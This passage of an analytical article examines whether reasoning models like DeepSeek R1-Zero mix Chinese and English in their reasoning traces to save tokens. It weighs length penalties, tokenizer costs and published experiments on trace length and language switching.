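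The 24 training runs covered four penalty strengths, including zero, each with and without a KL term, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Each combination had three random seeds. Nobody told the model that shorter alternatives existed. Without the KL term, every run with a penalty ended up choosing the shorter wording almost every time. With the KL term, the preference for the shorter wording rose more gradually as the penalty grew.

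For two correct wordings that differ by $\Delta$ tokens, Clark and colleagues derive the best policy under this reward. With $\beta$ for the strength of the KL term, their result amounts to

$$\text{odds after training}=\text{odds before training}\times e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

The formula assumes ideal training. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta=0.04$, two of the values they used, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter wording (its probability divided by that of the longer one) by about 1.3.

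The same formula should apply to a change of language, provided both versions lead to a correct answer. For the proof step that needs 20 tokens in English and 15 in Chinese, the five-token saving would multiply the odds of Chinese by about 3.5. If the starting model wrote that step in Chinese once in 1,000 times, it would now do so three or four times in 1,000. A moderate penalty therefore amplifies a tendency the model already has, but a switch that was rare before training remains rare afterward.

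Without a KL term, that limit disappears and only the length of training restricts the shift. The limit was also loose for R1-Zero. DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so small shifts could accumulate.

The habit of dropping "that" spread to similar phrases outside the training data, such as "sure (that)", but among four less similar constructions only one shifted, and only without the KL term. So a learned preference for brevity doesn't automatically extend to every way of saving tokens, and switching languages is a much bigger change than dropping a word.

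In the runs with neither a penalty nor a KL term, preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the seed. So training can produce a strong wording habit by chance, without rewarding it. A model that often switches to Chinese after training might have picked up the habit the same way.

### Truncation, averaging and selection

Developers have to limit how long an answer can be during training. An answer that reaches the limit before it states a result normally gets no reward for correctness, so a script that needs fewer tokens could help by fitting more reasoning under the limit. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards. Its accuracy and answer length both jumped when the limit rose, so the old limit had presumably been cutting off some useful reasoning.

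But switching to Chinese could have brought very few of those answers under the limit. With 2.5% fewer tokens, only traces that would have ended between 32,768 and about 33,600 tokens in English would have fit.

A lower limit affects many more answers. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Early in training, nearly half of the prompts earned nothing on all 16 attempts, mostly because the attempts were too long. Truncation this far below a model's usual length works as a length penalty.

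How an algorithm averages its updates over tokens also matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If a 900-token answer and a 1,000-token answer are both correct and have the same advantage, each token of the shorter one gets an 11% larger push, which favours brevity even without a length penalty. The effect reverses for wrong answers, because each token of a longer answer is pushed down less. Training would therefore slightly favour a script that needs fewer tokens when the answer is correct and slightly disfavour it when the answer is wrong.

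In practice, the effect seems to be longer traces. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and found that its answers kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation, which kept length from growing out of control and made wrong answers much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging. It also describes DAPO, a variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that tokens in long and short answers carry equal weight.

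PPO, an older algorithm, penalizes the model at every token for diverging from the reference model. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that these penalties add up over a long answer and may discourage length. GRPO avoids this by adding the penalty, called the KL term, to the loss separately. OpenAI has not published o1's training algorithm, so we don't know whether o1 was under this kind of pressure.

Developers can also favour short traces when they choose examples for later fine-tuning. If they sample several correct solutions and keep the shortest, a trace in a script that needs fewer tokens is more likely to be kept, and the next model learns to imitate it. DeepSeek, by contrast, filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks when it selected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples for R1. For an earlier, smaller set of examples, it had another model translate the reasoning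 into the language of the question.

### What length penalties do to traces

Length-penalised training often makes traces much shorter, sometimes without reducing accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues applied their 4,000-token limit to two small models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen models on R1's traces. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the same two models and penalised correct answers longer than the median correct answer to the same question. They put most of the penalty on steps that did little to raise the probability of the right answer.

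Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, trained MiMo-7B-RL, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. They penalized only attempts longer than the median, and only on problems where all eight attempts were correct. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a less selective penalty of 0.005 per token on a small Llama model, which greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

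| Source | Model | Average output length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 7,747 to 2,405 | higher on all five benchmarks |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 10,499 to 2,466 | higher on all five benchmarks |
| Li, Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 11,733 to 5,872 | 57.8% to 59.5% |
| Li, Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 9,988 to 4,367 | 42.3% to 46.5% |
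| Li, Duo and colleagues | MiMo-7B-RL | down 18.8% (step 170), 37.5% (step 385) | down 0.3 points, then 2.7 |
| *Selective Latent Thinking* | Llama-3.2-1B | 78.4 to 29.4 | 53.9% to 35.6% |

The starting lengths differ for the same model because the researchers used different benchmarks. The last row covers only GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

These savings are far larger than a change of script could explain, since Chinese saves about 5% on prose even under DeepSeek's tokenizer. Most of the reduction seems to come from doing less reasoning. Liu, Dong and colleagues split the traces on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, into steps at each blank line. Training cut the 7B model's average number of steps by 74%, from 461 to 118, but cut the tokens per step by only 15%, from 34 to 29. Wording that used fewer tokens, in any language, would mainly lower the tokens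 per step. The researchers also examined Laser-DE, a version of the same model that others had trained with a different length penalty. Its average number of steps fell to 175, but its tokens per step rose to 37.

Li, Duo and colleagues found that compression led to a telegraphic style, which largely disappeared when they went back to training for accuracy alone. Length also partly recovered: on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, 15 steps of compression cut the average length by 21%, but after another 145 steps of accuracy training the reduction was only 10%. If a penalty did cause language switching, the switching might similarly fade once the penalty ended.

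No published study appears to measure how length-penalised training affects language choice. Liu, Dong and colleagues count steps, tokens and transition words such as "Wait" and "However", but not languages. Their models would also be a poor test of switching to Chinese because they are built on Qwen models, whose tokenizers need about as many tokens for Chinese as for English. We would therefore expect little extra Chinese even if models do switch languages to save tokens. A better test would apply a length penalty to a model that uses DeepSeek's tokenizer and has no language reward.

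### R1-Zero's growing traces

R1-Zero does not fit easily with the idea that models switch languages to save tokens, because its traces grew longer throughout training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the increase as steady, with the model generating hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore and revise its solutions. Over the same training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nothing in the reward favoured short answers, and the model still mixed English and Chinese.

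A model can write more steps while using fewer tokens for each one, so growing length doesn't prove that pressure to save tokens had no influence. Truncation created some of that pressure on R1-Zero's longest answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO's averaging may have caused part of the growth in trace length, in which case not all of that growth reflects better reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the GRPO objective for whole answers but does not show how the training code averaged over tokens, so it is hard to tell how far this applies to R1-Zero. If it does apply, the averaging would also have slightly favoured shorter correct answers. But these pressures are weak, and traces still grew longer overall. R1-Zero therefore shows that language mixing can occur without a length penalty, and its mixing probably had a main cause other than pressure for brevity.

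### A habit or a choice?

A model ordinarily generates text one token at a time, so it doesn't compare two versions of a sentence and pick the shorter one, as the phrase "to save tokens" can suggest. The first token adds one token to the total whether it begins the 15-token Chinese version or the 20-token English version. At that point neither version exists, and nothing in this procedure counts how long each would be.

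Some decoding methods compare whole continuations. Beam search, for example, keeps several candidate texts and ranks them by total probability, which tends to favour short texts because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. But DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's training answers one token at a time, and Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested their models by sampling. Decoding is therefore unlikely to provide the reward for brevity that the token-saving explanation requires.

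Training can still teach a model to switch languages at certain kinds of step where switching has saved tokens, without the model calculating the saving each time. Training might also teach a model to estimate lengths, since some methods train models to meet a fixed token budget, but no one appears to have shown a model using such an estimate to choose a language.

A habit can also carry over to places where it saves no tokens, because the model learns from patterns across many traces. Li, Duo and colleagues applied their length penalty only to maths problems, yet answers also became 32% shorter on a coding benchmark and 33% shorter on a general-knowledge test. So one switch that uses extra tokens wouldn't refute the idea that models switch languages to save tokens. But if switches used extra tokens on average, in the kinds of problem the model was trained on, that would be strong evidence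 against it.

### What the token-cost account predicts

If saving tokens causes language switching, three things should follow:

1. **Length penalties should increase switching.** To compare training with and without a penalty, researchers would need a model whose tokenizer makes some language cheaper than English. They would need several seeds, because Clark and colleagues' unpenalised runs acquired strong preferences by chance. They would also have to leave out any reward for keeping to one language.
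2. **Switches should go to the language with the lowest token premium.** From English, a model with DeepSeek's tokenizer should switch to Chinese, at 0.95, and avoid Hindi, at 2.90. A model with OpenAI's o200k tokenizer should mostly stay in English, because Chinese, French, Arabic and Hindi all cost more. If it starts in Chinese, it should drift towards English.
3. **The direction should change when the tokenizer changes.** If researchers trained two models on the same text, one with DeepSeek's tokenizer and one with o200k, only the first should switch from English to Chinese to save tokens. If the amount of Chinese in the training data causes the switching, both models should switch to Chinese about equally often.

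## Are whole reasoning traces shorter in languages other than English?

Whole traces are often shorter in other languages, sometimes by more than 40%. Most of the difference comes from models writing less reasoning, since most of the languages tested need more tokens than English for the same content. The main evidence comes from *EfficientXLang* (Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra, 2025), which tested three open models on the same maths problems while they reasoned in English and in seven other languages.

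### The EfficientXLang experiment

The three models were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (built on Qwen2.5) and larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. They were always prompted in English to reason in a named language and give the final answer in English. The problems came from two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and two harder ones, the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Each model wrote 16 traces per problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

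R1 followed the language instruction in at least 90% of its traces in every language. It averaged 3,816 tokens in English and 3,009 in Chinese, or 21% fewer. The paper's tables show reductions from English as positive numbers (+21.1% for Chinese), but the table below shows them as negative.

| R1's reasoning language | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
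| Korean | −38% | −42% | −42% | −48% | −44% |
| Spanish | −33% | −25% | −22% | −37% | −30% |
| Arabic | −27% | −26% | −17% | −37% | −28% |
| Chinese | −18% | −14% | −27% | −20% | −21% |
| Russian | −37% | −27% | −1% | −13% | −14% |
| Turkish | −6% | +12% | +11% | −32% | −8% |
| Hindi | −18% | +1% | +14% | −26% | −8% |

Hindi and Turkish traces were longer than English ones on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, although the paper describes savings "across all settings". The overall column confirms that negative entries mean longer traces. With the four sets weighted equally, Hindi traces are about 8% shorter overall, which matches the paper's figure. They would be about 17% shorter if the negative entries also meant savings.

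Equal weighting also lets AIME 2025 dominate the averages, because its traces are the longest. On AIME 2025, R1 used about 2,060 fewer tokens per trace in Hindi than in English, but on AIME 2024 it used about 770 more. R1's overall saving in Hindi therefore depends heavily on one set of 30 problems.

R1 was also less accurate on AIME 2025 in every language other than English. Among traces in the requested language, 66% of the English ones reached the right answer, compared with 55% in Chinese, 50% in Hindi and 46% in Korean. Some of the shorter traces may have stopped before finding the solution. That can't fully explain the difference in length, because Korean traces were still 38% shorter than English ones on MATH-500, where accuracy was 74% or 75% in every language.

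### Cheaper tokens or less reasoning?

A trace can be short because each statement takes few tokens or because it contains few statements. The second quantity is verbosity. If $V$ is how much the model writes in language $\ell$ relative to English, measured in content, then the two combine roughly as

$$\frac{\text{tokens in }\ell}{\text{tokens in English}}=V\times\bigl(m+(1-m)P\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the token premium and $m$ is the share of the English trace that is notation, as before. R1 uses DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer, with premiums of 0.95 for Chinese, 1.70 for Arabic and 2.90 for Hindi. If half of each English trace is notation, the formula gives these estimates:

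| Language | Tokens relative to English | Effect of token cost | Implied verbosity $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.975 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 0.92 | 1.95 | 0.47 |

By this estimate, R1 wrote about a fifth less reasoning in Chinese than in English, and about half as much in Arabic and Hindi. The Arabic and Hindi figures are rough, because the share of notation is a guess and the token premiums come from news articles. Even if notation made up 80% of the trace, though, Hindi traces would contain about a third less reasoning than English ones. The Chinese estimate hardly depends on the guess, because the same text takes nearly as many tokens in Chinese as in English. At most 5 points of the 21% saving in Chinese can come from needing fewer tokens for the same content.

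To test the same question, Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the non-English traces into English, then compared their token counts with those of the traces R1 had written in English. Since both sets were now in English, a difference in length could no longer be explained by some languages needing more tokens to say the same thing. The translated traces were still shorter, and Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the reasoning itself differed.

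In one of their examples, Qwen3 was asked to simplify √242. In both English and Chinese, it factored 242 as 2 × 11 × 11 and got 11√2. In English, it then squared the answer to check it, checked the factorisation again, tried dividing by 11 first instead of 2, and wrote that it saw no mistakes. The Chinese trace, in translation, has none of these extra checks.

The control works only if GPT-4o translated everything. It may have condensed the traces, dropping hesitations and repeated checks because they add little to the meaning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes training a model to reason in Greek, reports that asking a translator to render a chain of thought "returns a tidy summary". The developers therefore had a model solve each question from scratch in Greek.

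Translation can preserve much of what makes a trace useful, though. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) found that models learned more from English traces automatically translated into the target language than from traces that a large model had written directly in that language.

A simple check would be to have GPT-4o translate English traces into Korean and back, and measure how much they shrank, but Ahuja and colleagues report no such test. They did have GPT-4o judge pairs of correct solutions, one originally in English and one translated into English. It preferred the translated trace in more than 90% of the MATH-500 comparisons for Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Russian and Spanish, but in only 56% for R1's Chinese traces, which was not significantly better than chance. If GPT-4o had tidied every translation heavily, the Chinese traces should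 have benefited too, especially since the judging instructions favoured concise answers. But it may have condensed some languages more than others.

The translation control also covers only problems that R1 solved at least once in both languages. That left 23 to 27 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, depending on the language, and about 385 of the 500 MATH-500 problems. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the problems most likely to produce a long, failed attempt in one language.

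Neither weakness matters much for the main conclusion, because the original token counts already support it. Arabic needs 70% more tokens than English for the same prose under R1's tokenizer, yet the Arabic traces had 28% fewer tokens before translation, so R1 must have written less in Arabic. The translation control would have mattered most for Chinese, which needs slightly fewer tokens than English for the same prose, but that difference is too small to explain the result.

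### When the model ignores the instruction

QwQ-32B's savings look much larger, at 90% in Korean and 88% in Spanish. But only 5.9% of its traces were in Korean when the prompt asked for Korean, and only 5.6% in Spanish when it asked for Spanish. Most traces stayed in other languages, mainly English, so an average over all of them should be near the English average of 6,249 tokens. The Spanish average is only 746, so it seems to cover mainly the few traces that followed the instruction, which may have come from the easiest problems. These figures are therefore nearly useless as evidence of savings.

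Qwen3 followed the instruction more often, but its largest saving, 73%, was also in a language it often failed to use. When asked to reason in Spanish, it did so in only 58% of traces. Its results for Chinese and Russian are more reliable because it used the requested language at least 98% of the time. Chinese traces had 28% fewer tokens than English ones, and Russian traces had 36% fewer. Qwen3's tokenizer uses about 3% more tokens for Chinese than for English, so tokenization cannot explain any of the Chinese saving.

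Models often don't think in the language they are told to use. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed models to think in the language of the prompt, and wrote the instruction in that language too. Qwen3-32B wrote about 1% of its sentences in Spanish when given the Spanish instruction. When the researchers started the trace with a Spanish sentence and had the model continue it, the share rose to 42%, but accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 63% to 55%. Any comparison of trace lengths by language therefore needs to include how often the model used each language.

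### Other comparisons of trace length

The pattern in R1 does not hold for every model. *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual mathematics benchmark, found that reasoning models did not consistently write their longest traces in any one language. *PluraMath* (2026), which added less widely represented languages, found no substantial difference in length between types of language, and the best models wrote almost equally long traces in all of them. In the less represented languages, models sometimes wrote less on harder problems, probably because they failed to reach a solution.

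For some models, reasoning traces are shortest in English. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and two Claude models 25 questions from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds, in 43 languages. The Claude models used the fewest tokens in English. In Thai, the questions took 2.71 times as many tokens as in English, and the models' output took 2.01 times as many. Claude's input and output lengths had a correlation of 0.95 across languages, as we would expect if the models wrote about the same amount of content in each language and the tokenizer determined the length. For GPT-5.1 the correlation was only 0.33, so differences in verbosity between languages probably mattered more.

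Sapenov and Savelka varied the language of the question and left the models free to reason in any language, so their results are not directly comparable with those for R1. The tasks also differed. Claude's output averaged about 340 tokens per question, which is too short to include much of the repeated checking that filled R1's English traces.

Counting characters exaggerates how short Chinese text is. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that, on questions of moral judgement, Chinese output from eight reasoning models had about a quarter as many characters as English output. Ordinary translations have about 2.8 English characters for each Chinese one, so the remaining difference suggests that the Chinese reasoning had roughly 30% less content. Chinese and English text use the same number of tokens when the English has about 2.7 times as many characters under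 DeepSeek's tokenizer, or about 3.6 times as many under GPT-4o's. The Chinese output would therefore need about a third fewer tokens than the English with DeepSeek's tokenizer, but only about a tenth fewer with GPT-4o's.

Changing the style of a trace can affect its length far more than changing its language. In *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, Li and Zhou (2026) had a large model rewrite 10,000 modern Chinese reasoning traces in Classical Chinese, a much terser written form, which cut the average length from 1,458 characters to 421. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen3 reasoning model on these rewrites and, as a control, another copy on concise rewrites in modern Chinese.

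With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model averaged 2,902 tokens of output and the Classical Chinese version 458, a drop of more than 80% with the same script and tokenizer. The copy trained on concise modern Chinese wrote even less. Both retrained models were slightly more accurate than the original at that limit, because the original often ran out of tokens before it answered. At a limit of 6,144 tokens, the original was the most accurate at 58.8%, followed by Classical Chinese at 55.6% and concise modern Chinese at 53.4%. Li and Zhou attribute much of the shortening to concise rewriting in general.

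*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes a similar effect in a model trained to reason in Japanese. On one biology question, its trace had 1,646 characters, while Qwen3-8B's English trace had 11,963. Both models answered correctly. Jinnai suspects the Japanese model wrote less because its training penalised it for exceeding 4,096 tokens. One pair of traces is weak evidence, but it shows why comparisons between differently trained models can mislead. R1's results avoid this problem because the same model wrote in all eight languages, but they can't show whether R1 wrote less in Korean because of the language or because its training happened to contain shorter Korean solutions.

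### The claimed 40% saving in coding

The popular claim that Chinese saves 40% of tokens concerns coding, where the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Ren and colleagues tested bug fixing on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems, and found Chinese-to-English ratios in prompt tokens from 0.98 to 1.28. But multiplying each model's average prompt tokens by its number of usable runs gives the same total in both languages. For MiniMax-2.7, an average of 298,720 tokens over 50 English runs and 382,974 over 39 Chinese runs both come to about 14.94 million. The totals for GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5 match just as closely.

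That can hardly be a coincidence. The researchers most likely divided the same total by two different numbers of runs. If so, the three ratios are 50/39, 50/46 and 48/49, which reflect how many runs failed in each language and aren't evidence for or against the 40% claim.

In the same study, Ren and colleagues used several tokenizers to count the tokens in the English and Chinese versions of 23 of the task descriptions. The Chinese versions took between 8% fewer and 15% more tokens than the English ones. The 8% saving came from an older GLM model's tokenizer, and none of the tokenizers came near a 40% saving. However, these counts cover only the task descriptions, not the models' reasoning.

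All three models fixed a smaller share of bugs when the description was in Chinese:

| Model | Fixed, English description | Fixed, Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 33 of 50 (66.0%) | 24 of 39 (61.5%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 50 (36.0%) | 12 of 46 (26.1%) |
| GLM-5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 27 of 49 (55.1%) |

With so few bugs, each of these gaps could be due to chance. Excluding failed runs may also have made the Chinese results look better than they should, if the excluded bugs were harder.

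To take failures into account, Ren and colleagues propose dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{average tokens per attempt}}{\text{share of bugs fixed}}$$

For GPT-5.4-mini, this gives about 234,000 prompt tokens per fixed bug in English (84,347 / 0.36) and about 351,000 in Chinese (91,681 / 0.261). The two token totals are the same, so the apparent 50% increase comes entirely from fixing 12 bugs in Chinese instead of 18 in English. The formula is sound, and it shows how a language that saves tokens on each attempt could still use more per fixed bug. If Chinese truly saved 5% per attempt, it would lose that advantage if its success rate were just below 34.2%, compared with 36% in English.

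Even with correct totals, the study would reveal little about reasoning traces. For every model, more than 80% of the tokens were prompt tokens, which in a coding task are mostly program files and the record of earlier steps. Ren and colleagues also did not report which language the models reasoned in.

### What the savings predict about switching

DeepSeek described R1-Zero as mixing English and Chinese, but Korean, Spanish and Arabic all saved more tokens than Chinese. If the length of whole traces determined which language R1 used, it should switch from English to Korean or Spanish before Chinese.

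Accuracy could explain why a model would avoid Korean, since a short trace is no use if the answer is wrong, but not why it would prefer Chinese to Spanish. At least one of R1's four traces per problem was correct and in the requested language for 88% of problems in Spanish and 83% in Chinese. The Spanish traces were also shorter, so on these figures Spanish would be the better choice for both accuracy and brevity.

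Training can reinforce only what a model already writes, which leaves a gap in the argument. Jinnai gave Qwen3-8B some initial training on Japanese traces and then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Japanese appeared in only 6 of 192 traces, all on tasks with explicit instructions to use it. R1-Zero's base model had learned mainly from English and Chinese text, so it may have produced too little Spanish reasoning for any saving to be rewarded. If so, token savings could have encouraged Chinese only because the model already wrote it, and could at most have influenced the choice among languages that the training data had made available.

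The ranking also applies only to whole traces. When a model writes one Chinese sentence in an English trace, it doesn't necessarily adopt the shorter style of an all-Chinese trace. The sentence may express the same step the model would have written in English, in which case it saves tokens only if that step takes fewer tokens in Chinese. Chinese is the most plausible candidate for this kind of saving in a DeepSeek model, where the same content takes slightly fewer tokens in Chinese than in English.

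## Do the switches inside mixed traces save tokens?

The switches inside mixed traces probably save very few tokens, and in some models they probably add a few. Nobody appears to have measured the saving directly. The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, in which Li, Xin and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania counted switches between English and Chinese in ten models. They suggested that mixing might help models use fewer tokens and express ideas more precisely, but they mainly measured accuracy. Their published figures are still enough to estimate how much the switches could save.

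### How the study detects switches

Equations look the same in English and Chinese text, so the detection program first deletes formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters. It then looks for unbroken runs of Chinese characters or Latin letters. It ignores single letters, function names such as "sin" and short capitalised labels such as "ABC", which usually name points or triangles. The program records a switch wherever a Chinese run is next to a Latin run. A Chinese sentence with one English word in the middle therefore contains two switches, one into English and one back.

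The program treats all other words in Latin letters as English. It therefore counts "Cauchy" in a Chinese sentence as a switch, although Chinese writers on mathematics often leave foreign names in Latin letters. It would not detect a switch from English to Spanish.

The main comparison used the 500 problems of MATH-500 in both English and Chinese. GPT-4o translated the problems, and the researchers corrected the translations by hand. The models wrote their answers with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. This makes the results repeatable but can miss switches that a model makes only occasionally when it samples.

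### Which way the models switch

The first two columns of figures show how many answers contained a switch. The third shows the share of tokens that were not in Chinese when the prompt was in Chinese. The last two show average output lengths from a run in which the researchers capped outputs at 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Mixed, Chinese prompts | Mixed, English prompts | Tokens outside Chinese | Length, Chinese prompts | Length, English prompts |
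|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14.8% | 0.0% | 1.42% | 1,041 | 971 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.23% | 672 | 1,009 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 0.6% | 4.28% | 1,580 | 1,870 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 0.5% | 0.48% | 3,420 | 3,546 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 4.2% | 2.53% | 1,556 | 1,793 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 0.08% | 1,441 | 1,604 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0.82% | 1,863 | 2,146 |
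| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 0.0% | 0.38% | 2,413 | 2,457 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.31% | 2,467 | 2,600 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.24% | 2,186 | 2,474 |

All ten models switched far more often from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese, the direction that attracted attention in January 2025. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 387 of its 500 answers to Chinese prompts but in only three of its answers to English prompts.

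Nine of the ten models also wrote shorter outputs on Chinese prompts; the exception was the base model Qwen2.5-32B. So most of these models tend to switch out of the language in which their traces are shorter. If a preference for short traces caused the switching, most switches should be into that language.

R1-Zero and R1 are the most informative cases because DeepSeek's tokenizer uses fewer tokens for Chinese than for English, so switching to save tokens would mean moving from English into Chinese. Neither model did this on any of the 500 English prompts, yet both switched from Chinese into English. A language reward could have influenced R1, but R1-Zero was trained without one. The Qwen models do switch in the direction that saves tokens, but the saving is small because their tokenizers need perhaps 3% more tokens for Chinese than for English.

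Li, Xin and colleagues found mixed answers more often in R1 than in R1-Zero, contrary to DeepSeek's account. They suggest that greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy. But R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in English, 0.82% against 0.38% for R1, so it switched less often but stayed in English for longer.

The 4,096-token limit affects the lengths, especially for QwQ-32B, whose averages are close to it. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the paper also gives lengths with a much higher limit, on three sets of problems:

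| Problems | Length, Chinese prompts | Length, English prompts | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 2,093 | 2,224 | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Gaokao Cloze (118) | 1,517 | 2,474 | 87.7% | 84.3% |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 11,095 | 6,742 | 36.7% | 53.3% |

Chinese prompts led to 39% fewer tokens on Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. They led to 6% fewer tokens on MATH-500 but 65% more on AIME 2024.

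The AIME result could mean that leaving Chinese saves tokens on hard problems, but a few failed attempts could also have produced it. The researchers let each answer run until the model stopped or began to loop, and at least one Chinese trace reached 32,768 tokens. Five traces of that length, in place of five average English ones, would account for the whole difference. The model solved 11 of the 30 problems from Chinese prompts, compared with 16 from English ones, and failed attempts tend to be long.

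### Four patterns of switching

Li, Xin and colleagues read QwQ-32B-Preview's outputs and describe four patterns of language switching. In the most common one, the model switches for a single word or phrase. For example, in a Chinese answer about polar coordinates, it writes that the division becomes "undefined" when x = 0, with only that word in English.

This example is the paper's one direct argument about tokens. The English word "undefined" is a single token, whereas 无意义 ("meaningless") and 未定义 ("not defined") each take two. Switching to English therefore halves the number of tokens, which doesn't support the popular idea that models switch to Chinese because it is compact. "Undefined" is also an unusually favourable example, because it is a built-in value in JavaScript and so probably common in the code that developers train tokenizers on.

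Besides token count, the researchers offer precision as an explanation for the switch to "undefined". 无意义 can describe a wasted effort, and 未定义 can suggest that a definition is still to come. Precision would be a reason to use the English word even if each of the three terms took one token.

The paper's example of a phrase-level switch into Chinese doesn't obviously save tokens. An English sentence about the ratio of similar triangles contains 相似 in place of "similar". "Similar" is a common word that normally takes one token, so the Chinese can at best match it. The same seems true of the paper's longer example, an English solution to a currency puzzle with one short Chinese sentence near the end, meaning "the consistent result is 6 Trinkets". The Chinese part uses six characters to replace four common English words, so it would have to fit into three tokens to save one.

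Models also switch to English for technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity" and "polynomial long division". Li, Xin and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity to store specialised vocabulary in several languages. If they are right, the model switches because it has learned the English term better, regardless of how many tokens the term takes.

The model also uses English for stock phrases, opening a Chinese sentence with "wait a minute" or ending a Chinese solution with "Final Answer". These phrases may come from fine-tuning examples. "Wait a minute" takes at least three tokens under most tokenizers. The Chinese equivalent, 等一下, has three common characters and should take three tokens at most, so this switch is unlikely to save tokens.

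Finally, the model sometimes changes language completely when it is stuck. In one example, it writes in Chinese that the question may be wrong, then continues in English with a new guess about what the problem means. This happens mostly on hard problems, and the model often fails to solve them even after switching. These passages can be long, so they may contain a large share of the English tokens even though they have little to do with finding a shorter phrase.

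### A ceiling on the saving

Even if every switch saved as much as "undefined", the effect on a whole trace would be small, because the models write so little outside the prompt's language. Let $s$ be the share of a trace's tokens in switched passages, and let $r$ be the cost of those passages relative to their translations into the prompt's language. Without the switches, the trace would be $1-s+s/r$ times as long as it is, so the switches save

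$$1-\frac{1}{1-s+s/r}$$

of the length it would otherwise have had. If every switched passage costs half as much as its translation, then $r=\tfrac12$ and the saving simplifies to $s/(1+s)$. For QwQ-32B-Preview, with 4.28% of its tokens outside Chinese, that is about 4.1%. For R1, with 0.38%, it is about 0.4%.

Those averages include answers with no switch. Averaging the same foreign tokens over only the mixed answers raises the shares to roughly 5.5% and 1.4%, and the savings to about 5% and 1.4%.

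A switch could save more than half the tokens in the text it replaces, since one English word could replace a Chinese phrase of four tokens. If every switch did that, QwQ-32B-Preview would save about 11% and R1 about 1%. But average savings that large are implausible, because the two languages need almost the same number of tokens for ordinary prose.

A more realistic estimate uses those ordinary rates. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote about 68 English tokens per answer to a Chinese prompt (4.28% of 1,580). If the same content took 3% more tokens in Chinese, the switches saved about two tokens per answer. R1 wrote about nine English tokens per answer. At DeepSeek's average rate, the same content would have taken slightly fewer tokens in Chinese, so R1's switches added about half a token per answer. The rates come from news articles and could be quite different for mathematical terms, but they would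 have to be very different for the switches to save or add many tokens.

The passages are also short. QwQ-32B-Preview switched 7.22 times per Chinese prompt, or between three and four times into English and back, with an average of about 19 tokens per passage. Its typical passage is probably shorter, because the average includes some complete changes of language. R1 switched 4.39 times per prompt, and its passages averaged about four tokens, enough for a word or two.

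### Effects on the rest of the trace

The ceiling covers only the switched words. A switch could also shorten the rest of the trace, for example if an English term leads the model to use a theorem that gives the answer directly. That saving would come from better reasoning rather than from words that take fewer tokens, but training would still reward it if the reward favoured short answers or if the better reasoning led to more correct ones.

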